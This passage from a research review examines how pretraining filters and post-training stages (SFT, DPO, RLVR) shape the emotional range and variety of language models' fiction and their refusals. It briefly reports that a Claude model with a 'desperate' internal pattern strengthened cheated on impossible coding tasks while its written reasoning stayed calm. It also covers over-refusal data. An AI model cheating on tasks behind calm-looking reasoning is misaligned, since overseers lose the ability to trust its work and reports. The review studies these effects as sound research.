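Developers can also ask a language model to grade pages against written criteria, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM. Their scores run from 0, for text suitable for everyone, to 5, for highly unsafe text. A page gets the highest score that any part of it deserves. Mild profanity, references to alcohol and "casual mentions of stressful topics" all get a 1, and a brief mention of self-harm gets a 3. A chapter in which a widow drinks a glass of wine and worries about the hospital bill would apparently not get a 0.

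The researchers gave each page the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred a filter that was too strict to one that was too lenient. They report that this marked some harmless pages as unsafe. The graders they tried along the way could be much worse. One gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, apparently because it opened with a joke about the earth ending in a "merciful ball of fire". Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

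This is some of the clearest evidence of a filter that could remove ordinary human trouble from a corpus. The rewriting that followed went further. The instructions for turning unsafe pages into a podcast script said to remove or rephrase traumatic content and end with a "positive and constructive message". The instructions for a TED-style talk also required a positive ending. The intended audience was middle school students. In several of the formats, every sentence had to be safe on its own, so a villain could not make a convincing threat.

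In at least one case, developers have deliberately trained a model on a large amount of text with uplifting conclusions. They produced this text by rewriting harmful web pages as lessons, and they didn't test whether the model's fiction became more consoling.

### What audits have found missing

Filters can remove text that their designers would have wanted to keep. An early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a corpus made by filtering a single snapshot of the web, and found that the blocklist had disproportionately removed text by and about minority individuals. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a list of sexual terms, for instance, can easily catch pages on which gay people discuss their own lives.

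Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024. They identified people mentioned in the pages, grouped them by gender and origin, and calculated how much of the text about each group each filter would remove.

| Type of filter | Share of text about identified people removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklists (two tested) | 0.4–4.2% |
| Toxicity classifiers (three tested) | 0.1–0.9% |
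| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 11–17% |
| Quality filter based on web pages upvoted on Reddit | 33–45% |

The larger blocklist removed 4.2% of the text about Western women and 2.3% of the text about Western men. The quality filters instead tended to remove more of the text about men. Because filters differ in what they remove, the C4 audit is weak evidence about corpora built with different methods.

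The difference in scale matters more for the gap hypothesis. In this test, the quality filters removed far more text than the word lists and toxicity filters, which removed very little. People who suspect that developers have "censored" the training data usually have the word lists and toxicity filters in mind. If a gap in writing about pain exists, a filter meant to select well-edited prose could be a more likely cause than one meant to remove harmful text. By this report's definition, such a gap would be unintended, even though the developer chose the filter.

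None of these figures measures the loss of writing about illness, grief or abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted people they could match to Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, so their method would mostly miss a private person writing about her husband's dementia. *AboutMe* (2024) comes somewhat closer, because it uses people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites to study how filters treat their pages. Researchers could extend this approach to people who describe themselves as patients, carers or survivors. They would need to compare how much of this writing each filter keeps with how much it keeps of other personal writing of similar quality, because a filter that removes grief memoirs might only be removing blogs in general.

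Outsiders can't run that test on commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to disclose less about filtering than earlier ones did, and they listed the reports on GPT-4 and Claude among those that don't mention a strategy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading developers have since mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but without precise details of what they removed or how much. Public information doesn't rule out that the filters removed gore, instructions for weapons, or much of the sad poetry.

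### Training only on the safest text

Retraining a model on changed text can show more than an audit can. The SafeLM experiments are useful because the researchers changed the data in steps. They scored 600 billion tokens for safety, then trained small models on a mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. One version used the original pages and another used only pages with a score of 0. Further versions added, in turn, rewritten pages, conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and "moral education" articles explaining why such requests are harmful.

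All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included some examples of refusals. After it, they all almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with, after mathematics training |
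|---|---|
| Original pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text was the most likely to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think it had too little exposure to unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The difference from the model trained on the original pages was small, at five points, and appeared only after the extra mathematics training. Still, the result goes against a simple gap hypothesis, which predicts that a model trained on little harmful text will avoid harmful subjects more.

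Adding text that demonstrated a response is what reduced compliance. This suggests that a model learns to avoid a subject from examples of someone avoiding it or explaining why it should be avoided, not merely from the subject being rare. If this also holds for fiction, deleting tragic stories would leave a model less skilled at tragedy but not necessarily more inclined to console. The rewritten pages, with their patient parents and positive endings, would be a more plausible source of that inclination than the deletions.

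The evidence on over-refusal is mixed, but the reported effects are small. On 300 harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects, the safety-trained models were about as helpful as the ordinary one. The same paper's introduction, however, mentions modest losses in helpfulness from over-refusal. Answering a harmless question about a controversial subject is also much easier than writing a good scene about it.

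SafeLM complicates the comparison between a base model and its finished version because its pretraining text included refusals. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. A base model trained on this text could refuse requests, or write characters who refuse them, before any post-training. Someone who didn't know about the added data might conclude that the model learned to refuse from the open web.

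Researchers can study each change separately using the released versions of the model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) describes checkpoints for the original mixture, the safe-only filter, the rewritten text, the tags that mark unsafe passages, the refusals, and everything combined. The study is mainly about whether refusals survive tampering. The most useful experiment here would use the same checkpoints to continue the opening of the story about the dead father a thousand times each, then count how many continuations include a letter in a drawer. Models this small write clumsy stories, but a letter in a drawer is still easy to recognise.

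### When the safety text arrives

The result depends on when safety text is introduced as well as how much of it there is. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on the same kinds of data, for 600 billion tokens each, but varied when the safety text began. One model received rewritten and refusal text from the start, others only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one trained on safe text throughout without these additions.

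With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% produced the fewest harmful completions as base models, and the safe-only model produced the most. The pattern was similar after instruction training. The model that started at 0% saw the most safety text but didn't do best, so the amount of safety text doesn't fully explain the result. Sam and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that a model may need a general grasp of language first, and that very early safety text could teach it shallow rules instead.

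Adding safety text earlier slightly improved compliance with ordinary harmless requests, so in this experiment more safety text didn't cause more over-refusal. This is a little surprising if one expects caution to build up with exposure. Perhaps the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues resemble helpful explanations, and so also teach the model how to answer.

The effect on factual knowledge is less clear. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with rewritten text from the start, possibly because deleting unsafe pages also deletes facts. But in the earlier SafeLM experiments, training only on the safest pages lowered the trivia score only from 35.2% to 34.6%. A strict safety filter therefore doesn't necessarily reduce factual knowledge, even when it removes a lot of text.

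### Why some toxic text can help

If deleting harmful text can leave a model less safe, including some of it might help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, ranging from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained each model twice to reduce the influence of chance.

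An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. With 10% forum text, the base model's score rose from 41.4 to 49.5. After DPO, however, the model with forum text scored only 27.5, while the model without it scored 38.9. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the two models scored similarly, at 37.6 and 39.3. Adding more forum text didn't always lower the score after DPO, which fell slightly further at 15% but rose to 29.3 at 20%.

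The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so concepts must partly overlap. If the unit vector vᵢ is the direction that represents concept i, its entanglement with the others is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

An entanglement value near 0 means that training can change the concept with little effect on others. A value near 1 means that another concept lies in almost the same or exactly the opposite direction and will change with it. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, but its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, they measured something related: how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from internal activity. The classifier was more accurate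 on the model trained with forum text.

This suggests that a gap in pretraining could combine with later training to soften fiction. A model that has seen little cruelty might represent it in nearly the same direction as anger, grief and sharp disagreement. A developer who then trained it to be less cruel would unintentionally train it to be less angry and less sad too. Li, Chen and colleagues studied toxicity, not grief, so this is an extrapolation, but their models and method would be a reasonable place to start testing it.

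It also means that a filter can have opposite effects on a base model and on the finished assistant. Base models trained with forum text were more toxic than those trained without it, but after DPO they were less toxic. The gap hypothesis, as people usually state it, leaves out this later training step.

### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

A model that writes no convincing death scenes may not have learned how, or it may have learned how but do something else. O'Brien and colleagues created a clear case of the first. To test whether removing text about dangerous biology would keep a model from learning about it, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered and unfiltered text.

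The filter combined a word list with a classifier. A language model built the list by extracting key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then searched the pretraining text and approved the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. In the two-stage version, a classifier examined the rest and allowed harmless biology back in. The strictest version discarded everything the word list caught. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so deliberately creating a gap in the training data takes fairly little computation.

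On questions about the removed material where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge showed no apparent decline. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Filtering had removed the information without training the models to avoid using it.

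A similar test would work for fiction. A researcher could show a model several stories that end without resolution and ask for another. If the training data merely contained too few such stories, the examples should help a great deal, as the abstracts did. If the model still wrote the forgiving letter, lack of exposure would be a poor explanation, and something in training would have made the model prefer the letter. Strong enough examples can also override a preference, so the test would be most informative when the examples failed.

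Filtering may also be unable to keep a model from learning about unresolved endings. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with biology seemed to conflict with the SafeLM results, where filtering had made models less safe. They speculate that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without any special information. Ending a story with a locked door and no letter requires no precise knowledge, unlike identifying a mutation that lets a virus spread through the air. News reports, court records and ordinary conversation often describe deaths without drawing a lesson from them, and no realistic filter would remove all of these accounts.

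The distinction is still a hypothesis, and skilled fiction may fall in between. Any model can end a story before the characters reconcile, but making the reader feel the lack of a reconciliation takes skill, which may depend on a fairly small number of good books. The biology models had no instruction training and mostly answered multiple-choice questions, so they provide no direct evidence about how a filtered assistant would write.

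### Text about how AI behaves

A model can also learn from descriptions of behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model later acts. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to an existing training mixture reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, with a marginal loss of general abilities. Post-training weakened the effect on behaviour but didn't remove it.

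Adding text doesn't always work so well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to strengthen their filter, but found no convincing benefit. In some cases the documents even improved the filtered models' scores on questions the models were supposed to get wrong. The subject of a set of documents doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from them.

The result suggests that models may learn to avoid pain and conflict from text about AI assistants, a possibility the usual gap hypothesis misses. The web contains many descriptions of assistants as polite, soothing and unwilling to take sides, and a model trained to play one may draw on them. It may also draw on text that assistants wrote. Dodge and colleagues found machine-generated text in C4, mostly from older tools such as translation systems, and any crawl made since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is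 likely to include some of its stories and advice. A base model could then learn to write the consoling letter from pretraining, even though the habit began in another model's post-training. Researchers could test this by comparing base models trained on crawls from before and after 2022, with the same filters and mixture of sources.

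## The same model before and after post-training

A developer can save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. If the developer releases these checkpoints, researchers can give each one the same task and see when a habit becomes more or less common. If the base model writes angry scenes and the version after SFT rarely does, then the pretraining text contained enough anger for the model to learn to write such scenes, and something during SFT made it write them less often.

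Comparing the model before and after each stage separates the stages, but each stage changes several things. SFT usually brings new text, new writers and a new prompt format together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The stages also build on each other, so DPO may seem to do little only because SFT had already removed most of what DPO would have removed.

### Four checkpoints and 3,023 *New Yorker* stories

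The most detailed comparison for fiction is *Narrative Flattening*, in which Li and colleagues tested the 32B Olmo 3 base model and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019, along with 230 stories from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, had each checkpoint write five continuations from each cut, and compared these with what the human author wrote next.

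A classifier gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. The "conflict" family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it measures hostile feeling in individual sentences, which is narrower than conflict in a plot. It would count a man swearing at a jammed drawer but not a custody battle told in calm sentences.

These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories, as percentages of sentences:

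| Label | Human authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Conflict fell mostly during SFT, while surprise and curiosity fell mostly during DPO. RLVR changed very little, which makes sense because it rewards answers a program can check.

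The study's closest measure of ambiguity is the surprise and curiosity family, and it is a rough one. The family includes confusion and curiosity, which an unresolved story might well contain, but it also includes realization, such as a widow suddenly understanding what her marriage meant. The fall from 26% to 13% therefore doesn't show whether endings became more or less open.

### Conflict fell but sadness didn't

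The finished model wrote slightly more sadness and loss than the human authors did (10.9% of sentences compared with 8.6%), and slightly more fear. Post-training therefore didn't remove pain from these stories. This is evidence against the idea that training simply teaches models to avoid negative emotions, because such training should have reduced grief along with anger.

The result is compatible with consoling endings. If a character weeps for two pages and then finds a letter of forgiveness, the classifier registers only the weeping because it has no label for consolation. Russell and colleagues found something similar in whole stories, where Gemini combined the bleakest settings with the tidiest endings.

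The rise in sadness from the base model's 2.0% is less certain than the difference between the finished model and the human writers, whose sentences were about the same length. The base model's continuations averaged about 12 sentences of roughly 41 words each, while the human ones averaged about 56 sentences of roughly 16 words. Each sentence gets only one label, so a long sentence containing both grief and anger may count only as conflict.

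Cutting the stories at different points gives a rough view of what happens near their endings. Li and colleagues define "affective charge" as the total of conflict, surprise and curiosity. When the SFT version wrote the last 60% of a story, its charge was 42.5%, close to the human writers' 42.0%. When it wrote only the last tenth, its charge was 29.2%, compared with 39.5% for the human writers. After DPO and RLVR, the charge stayed near 20% wherever the story was cut. So SFT may have calmed the endings first, and DPO may then have calmed the rest of the story. Some of the calm may come from the instruction, which asked these versions to bring the story to its conclusion.

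### The base model's extra conflict

The base model's 46.7% is more than twice the human share. Li and colleagues suggest this is because web text contains too much writing from emotionally marked genres. But the excess appeared only with the *New Yorker* openings. For the workshop stories, conflict was 12.2% in the base model's continuations and 11.2% in the human ones, and for StoryStar it was 9.7% and 9.9%. If training on web text had simply made the model write more anger, the anger should have appeared in those two sets too.

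The sampling temperature may be part of the reason. The researchers set it to 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common. A base model may drift off task more at that temperature than a post-trained model, because it hasn't been trained to stay on task.

The base model never wrote much less conflict than people did, which matters more for the gap hypothesis than why it wrote so much. The finished model wrote about half as much conflict as the human authors for the workshop stories (5.9%) and StoryStar (5.2%), and less than half for *The New Yorker*. In this family of models, then, the shortage of conflict arose after pretraining, so the filtering described in the previous section is an unlikely cause.

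### Did the finished model end up farther from human writing?

Li and colleagues claim that conflict, surprise and neutral narration each ended up farther from the human level after post-training than in the base model, and on the opposite side. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, which went from 15.5 percentage points below the human level to 16.4 above, a difference in distance of less than a point. Conflict ended up closer to the human level, going from about 27 points above it to about 12 below. So did surprise and curiosity, which went from 11.5 points above to 8 below.

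Ratios support more of the claim, but not all of it. The base model wrote 2.3 times as much conflict as the human authors, who wrote 2.6 times as much as the finished model. By this measure, conflict and surprise both end slightly farther from the human level than they started, but neutral narration now ends closer.

Matching the human mixture of emotions across all the labels would require relabeling about 38 of every 100 sentences by the base model, but only about 21 of every 100 by the finished model. Post-training overcorrected the base model's excess of conflict, leaving too little, but it still brought the overall mixture closer to the human one.

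### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The researchers also compared the base and finished versions of three models from other companies, but not the stages in between. Each cell below gives the affective charge of the base model, then of the finished model, with the human figure in brackets. The human figures differ between models because the researchers recalculated them for the stories each model had continued.

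| Model | *The New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The charge fell in every case, as Li and colleagues emphasise. But on the *New Yorker* stories, the post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models scored within about two points of the human writers. On the other two sets, all three still wrote with more charge than people did, and Llama with more than twice as much. Only Olmo ended up well below the human level.

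The evidence that post-training lowers the emotional charge of models' fiction is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes their fiction calmer than human fiction comes from a single family of models. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Olmo 3 from late 2025, so newer training methods may have a stronger effect. The Allen Institute's data may also be unusual. We can't tell from the combined charge whether the other models' fiction lost anger but kept its sadness, as Olmo's did.

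### Variety within and between stories

Post-training also made the stories more uniform. Li and colleagues converted each sentence to a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between each sentence and the next. They then calculated how uneven these steps were:

CV = (standard deviation of the steps) / (average step).

The value is high for a story that spends a page at a kitchen table and then jumps ten years, and low for one that moves on by about the same amount with every sentence. For *The New Yorker*, the average was 0.104 for human authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after both DPO and RLVR. The finished model's stories move at a steadier pace than the human ones but not a slower one, since their average step was slightly longer.

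The stories also became more alike after post-training. The base model's stories varied in style about six times as much as the human ones, while the finished model's varied about half as much as the human ones. The openings also had less effect on the continuations. Among the human authors, affective charge ranged from 23% on StoryStar to 41% in *The New Yorker*, but in the finished model's continuations it ranged only from 17% to 21%, despite instructions to keep each story's tone and style.

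In one example, a painter wakes after an uncanny episode in which a painted room seemed to enter ordinary life. The base model continued the story with "Something was terribly wrong." The finished model wrote that he "felt strangely refreshed". The researchers chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common such continuations are.

Other researchers had already found that post-training reduces variety. According to Li and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced less varied text than SFT alone. Murthy and colleagues found less conceptual variety in finished models than in their base versions. West and Potts found that base models did better at tasks requiring unpredictable output, including creative writing. These studies didn't settle which stage was responsible. *Where does output diversity collapse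 in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarizes earlier work that attributed the loss to DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks and SFT for reasoning.

The researchers' own experiment suggests why the answers differed. They followed two lines of 7B Olmo 3 models that went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. For 15 kinds of task, the researchers generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

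The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct line was 38% below the base model after SFT, then lost another 23 percentage points at DPO and 5 in the last stage. The two lines ended with similar shares of the original variety, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early drop to its SFT examples, because only two models had written them, while the Instruct examples came from several sources. But the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model, so its 38% loss at that stage also reflects a partial recovery from the Think model's larger loss.

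This limits what we can infer from Olmo about other companies' models. Conflict fell mainly at SFT in the 32B Instruct line, but with different data it might have fallen at DPO instead. If the Allen Institute built the 32B line as it built the 7B one, the single step from "base" to "SFT" also includes two rounds of fine-tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues found a similar narrowing on contested questions, where the Think line lost 78% of its variety on one set of prompts. Their measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared. A model that always gives the same careful list of considerations and a model that always takes the same side would both count as uniform, though only the first is avoiding conflict.

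### What else could explain the change

The base model in *Narrative Flattening* received only the opening of a story, while the later versions also received instructions. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instructions as plain text. For *The New Yorker*, the instructions lowered the base model's affective charge from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the 36.5% after SFT. They didn't make the pace of the stories steadier.

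For style, however, most of the apparent effect of SFT came from the instructions. With them, the stylistic variation between the base model's *New Yorker* stories fell from about three times the human level to 0.70 times. SFT lowered it only a little further, to 0.52. (These figures come from a separate calculation, so they don't match the sixfold variation above.)

This control left out the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues, who attribute some of the lost variety to such templates. The comparisons between SFT, DPO and RLVR avoid the problem because all three versions used the same format. So the halving of surprise and curiosity at DPO is easier to attribute to training than the fall in conflict at SFT.

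The emotion classifier is another weak point, since it learned mostly from labels that GPT-5.5 assigned to 12,000 sentences of literary prose. People checked 1,000 of these, and their agreement with GPT-5.5 was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out sentences, the classifier matched GPT-5.5's label family about 66% of the time and found only about half of the conflict sentences.

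Li and colleagues argue that such errors make the gap between human and machine text look smaller than it is, because the same classifier judged both. This holds if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both, but the researchers tested it on sentences from existing literary prose, not on the models' continuations. If machine-written characters tend to show anger by tightening their jaws, for example, and the classifier labels a tightened jaw neutral, it would miss more anger in the machine text and the gap would look too large. The gap remained when the researchers used the classifier's probabilities instead of its top choice, with a charge of 41.1% for human authors and 24.2% for the finished model.

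Li and colleagues didn't alter the training data, so even a perfect classifier wouldn't let them identify the cause. They can only list candidates, such as task-oriented prose in the SFT examples or the conventional preferences of the people and models that judge answers.

Counting what the training data contains may not explain what a model writes either. Hamilton and Mimno found fan fiction, crude humour and adult content among the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, yet the finished model rarely writes anything like them. The name "Elias" appears about 53 times per million words in those stories and 2,428 times per million in the stories they collected from four finished models. They didn't test a base model, so their study can't show when the name became so common. Repeating the study with each Olmo checkpoint would be an easy way to find out.

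### Is this just good editing?

The base model wrote furious 40-word sentences in very different styles, and post-training made its writing calmer and more consistent. A magazine editor might see nothing wrong with these results, since cutting excess emotion and keeping a consistent voice is part of an editor's job.

Li and colleagues reply first that the finished model ended up farther from human writing than the base model was, but this is mostly wrong, as shown above. Their second reply is stronger. They argue that *The New Yorker* is itself heavily edited, so a model that was learning to edit should have moved toward its style. Instead, on their measure, the distance from the human *New Yorker* style rose from 0.25 to 0.52. They acknowledge, though, that the base model scored well partly because its styles were so scattered that some overlapped with nearly everything.

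Post-training may have improved the stories even though it made them less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories by the base and finished 7B models, it chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Those models' stories were 63% less varied, with 16 attempts at one prompt amounting to about 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. But GPT-4.1 mini may be biased towards the kind of stories the finished models write, and the base model's rambling stories are easy to beat. Neither study asked human readers which stories they preferred.

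The editing defence works much better for one story than for many. Good editing can improve a manuscript without making it resemble others, but when Olmo wrote five continuations of the same opening, their style varied less than half as much after RLVR as it had in the base model. Most of that drop came between SFT and DPO, where the prompt format was the same and the continuations were of similar length. Someone who reads a single AI-written story may reasonably find it well edited, and would notice the similarity only after reading several.

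### Base models refused too

Some base models already refused harmful requests before post-training, although refusal seems to be the clearest product of post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and finished versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base versions refused 48% and the finished versions refused 90%. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

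A base model that begins an answer with "As an AI" has quite possibly seen text written by a chatbot. Other researchers objected that these weren't pure base models. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Qwen2's pretraining text included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and much the same might have been true of Qwen 1.5. The experimenters accepted this as a limitation.

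LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, and its refusals are harder to attribute to ChatGPT output in the training data because its web text came from before ChatGPT's release. However, these refusals were short and blunt, and often gave the reason that the model didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. People often write things like "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" online, so such an answer counts as a refusal but may have nothing to do with caution.

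The refusal rate also depended heavily on how the request was framed. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused only 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt just labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though often in the same clueless way. Nobody had trained Pythia to be a polite assistant, so it had apparently learned from its training text to predict that such an assistant would refuse.

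A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and the prompt affects which one it imitates. This helps reconcile the refusals with the conflict in Olmo's fiction. The model may continue the opening of a *New Yorker* story as a novelist would, and respond to a harmful request addressed to an assistant as an assistant would, by refusing. After post-training, the model usually writes as the assistant. Fiction might become softer because the model writes stories that way too.

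The base Olmo 3 isn't pure in this sense either, but its training data is public, so researchers could count the refusals in it and train a small model without them. Outsiders couldn't do this for Gemma or Qwen.

### Emotion representations in Claude

The studies above examined what models write, but in April 2026 researchers at Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes how they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. From these recordings they extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Artificially strengthening some of these patterns changed the model's behaviour, so at least some of them have a causal effect on it. The researchers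 stress that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

They found that the patterns came from pretraining, and that post-training changed when and how strongly they were active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activity of patterns such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", and reduced the activity of high-intensity ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

This looks a lot like the change in Olmo's fiction, which kept its sadness but lost most of its anger. Enthusiasm is pleasant, so the fall in "enthusiastic" suggests that post-training may lower the intensity of both good and bad emotions. A model like that could easily write a mournful funeral scene but still struggle to write a shouting match at the graveside.

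The resemblance could be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models and measured different things. More "gloomy" activity also doesn't guarantee gloomier stories, because a model's internal activity doesn't always show in its tone. When Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" pattern during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

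There is also some doubt about what the patterns represent. To avoid finding only word associations, the researchers had told Claude not to use the name of the emotion or its synonyms in the stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well this precaution works by applying a similar procedure to static word vectors, a much simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. These vectors reproduced most of the evidence that emotions could be decoded from the text. If a story describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest, those words largely indicate his desperation even if "desperate" never appears. This weakens the claim that the patterns represent emotions in some deeper sense, but not the finding that strengthening them changes what Claude does.

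Anthropic doesn't present the shift toward brooding as intentional. It suggests choosing future pretraining text that includes examples of healthy emotional regulation, such as "composed empathy" and resilience under pressure. If a developer did that, the base model might already respond calmly, just as SafeLM's base model already produces refusals.

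## Experiments with refusal training

Each stage of post-training changes several things at once, so researchers can learn more by changing only one. Several groups have done this with refusal training. Their experiments explain fairly well why models refuse too much, but provide much less evidence about why models write gentle stories.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

An early experiment in deliberate design taught GPT-3, then a base model, how to answer questions on sensitive topics, not only which ones to decline. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, published in 2021 by the OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison, aimed to make the model answer according to a chosen set of values, using very little data.

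They chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On abuse, the model should oppose violence and encourage people at risk to seek help. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan unless an opinion undermines human rights or the law. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. Bereavement was on a longer list of sensitive topics but didn't get its own position.

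The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly. The answers were 40 to 340 words long. The writing guidelines specified an encyclopedic style with "No feelings/subjectivity", no anecdotes, and a closing sentence that summarised the answer.

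Some of the answers steer away from the question. The writer answered "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" with advice to contact someone trustworthy, a domestic violence hotline or the police, and didn't mention the scar. The answer to "Why does my boss yell?" lists possible reasons, including joy, and advises against yelling back. In these examples, people deliberately wrote the redirection and the calm into the training data.

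After fine-tuning, human evaluators rated how well the model's answers matched the positions, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
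| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Fine-tuning on eighty answers raised the average score in every category, though only slightly for terrorism. The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the effect extended well beyond the examples. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models' answers matched the positions less well, so good prose alone doesn't explain the change.

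The ratings measured how closely an answer agreed with OpenAI's positions, not how interesting it was. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the base model described an old man with grandchildren but no wife, who reaches the end of his life "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned model replied that it depends on who you ask, then listed what some people, other people and still others believe. The training set contained a very similar question with an answer structured the same way. The base model's reply is strange, but it could be the start of a story. The fine-tuned reply is deliberately blander because the researchers wanted the model to treat beauty as subjective.

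### How refusal training works

Refusal training can use the same method as PALMS, with example answers that decline the request. The developer needs harmful prompts and a suitable refusal for each. People often write the prompts, and models often generate the refusals.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 2,000 questions from a dataset of hired workers' attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, turn the questions into instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They reviewed the replies themselves. In one case, "What's the worst insult?" became a request for a list of the worst insults, and the reply recommended being kind and respectful "even in challenging situations". Training on this pair teaches a model to decline the request, but also exposes it to advice about good manners.

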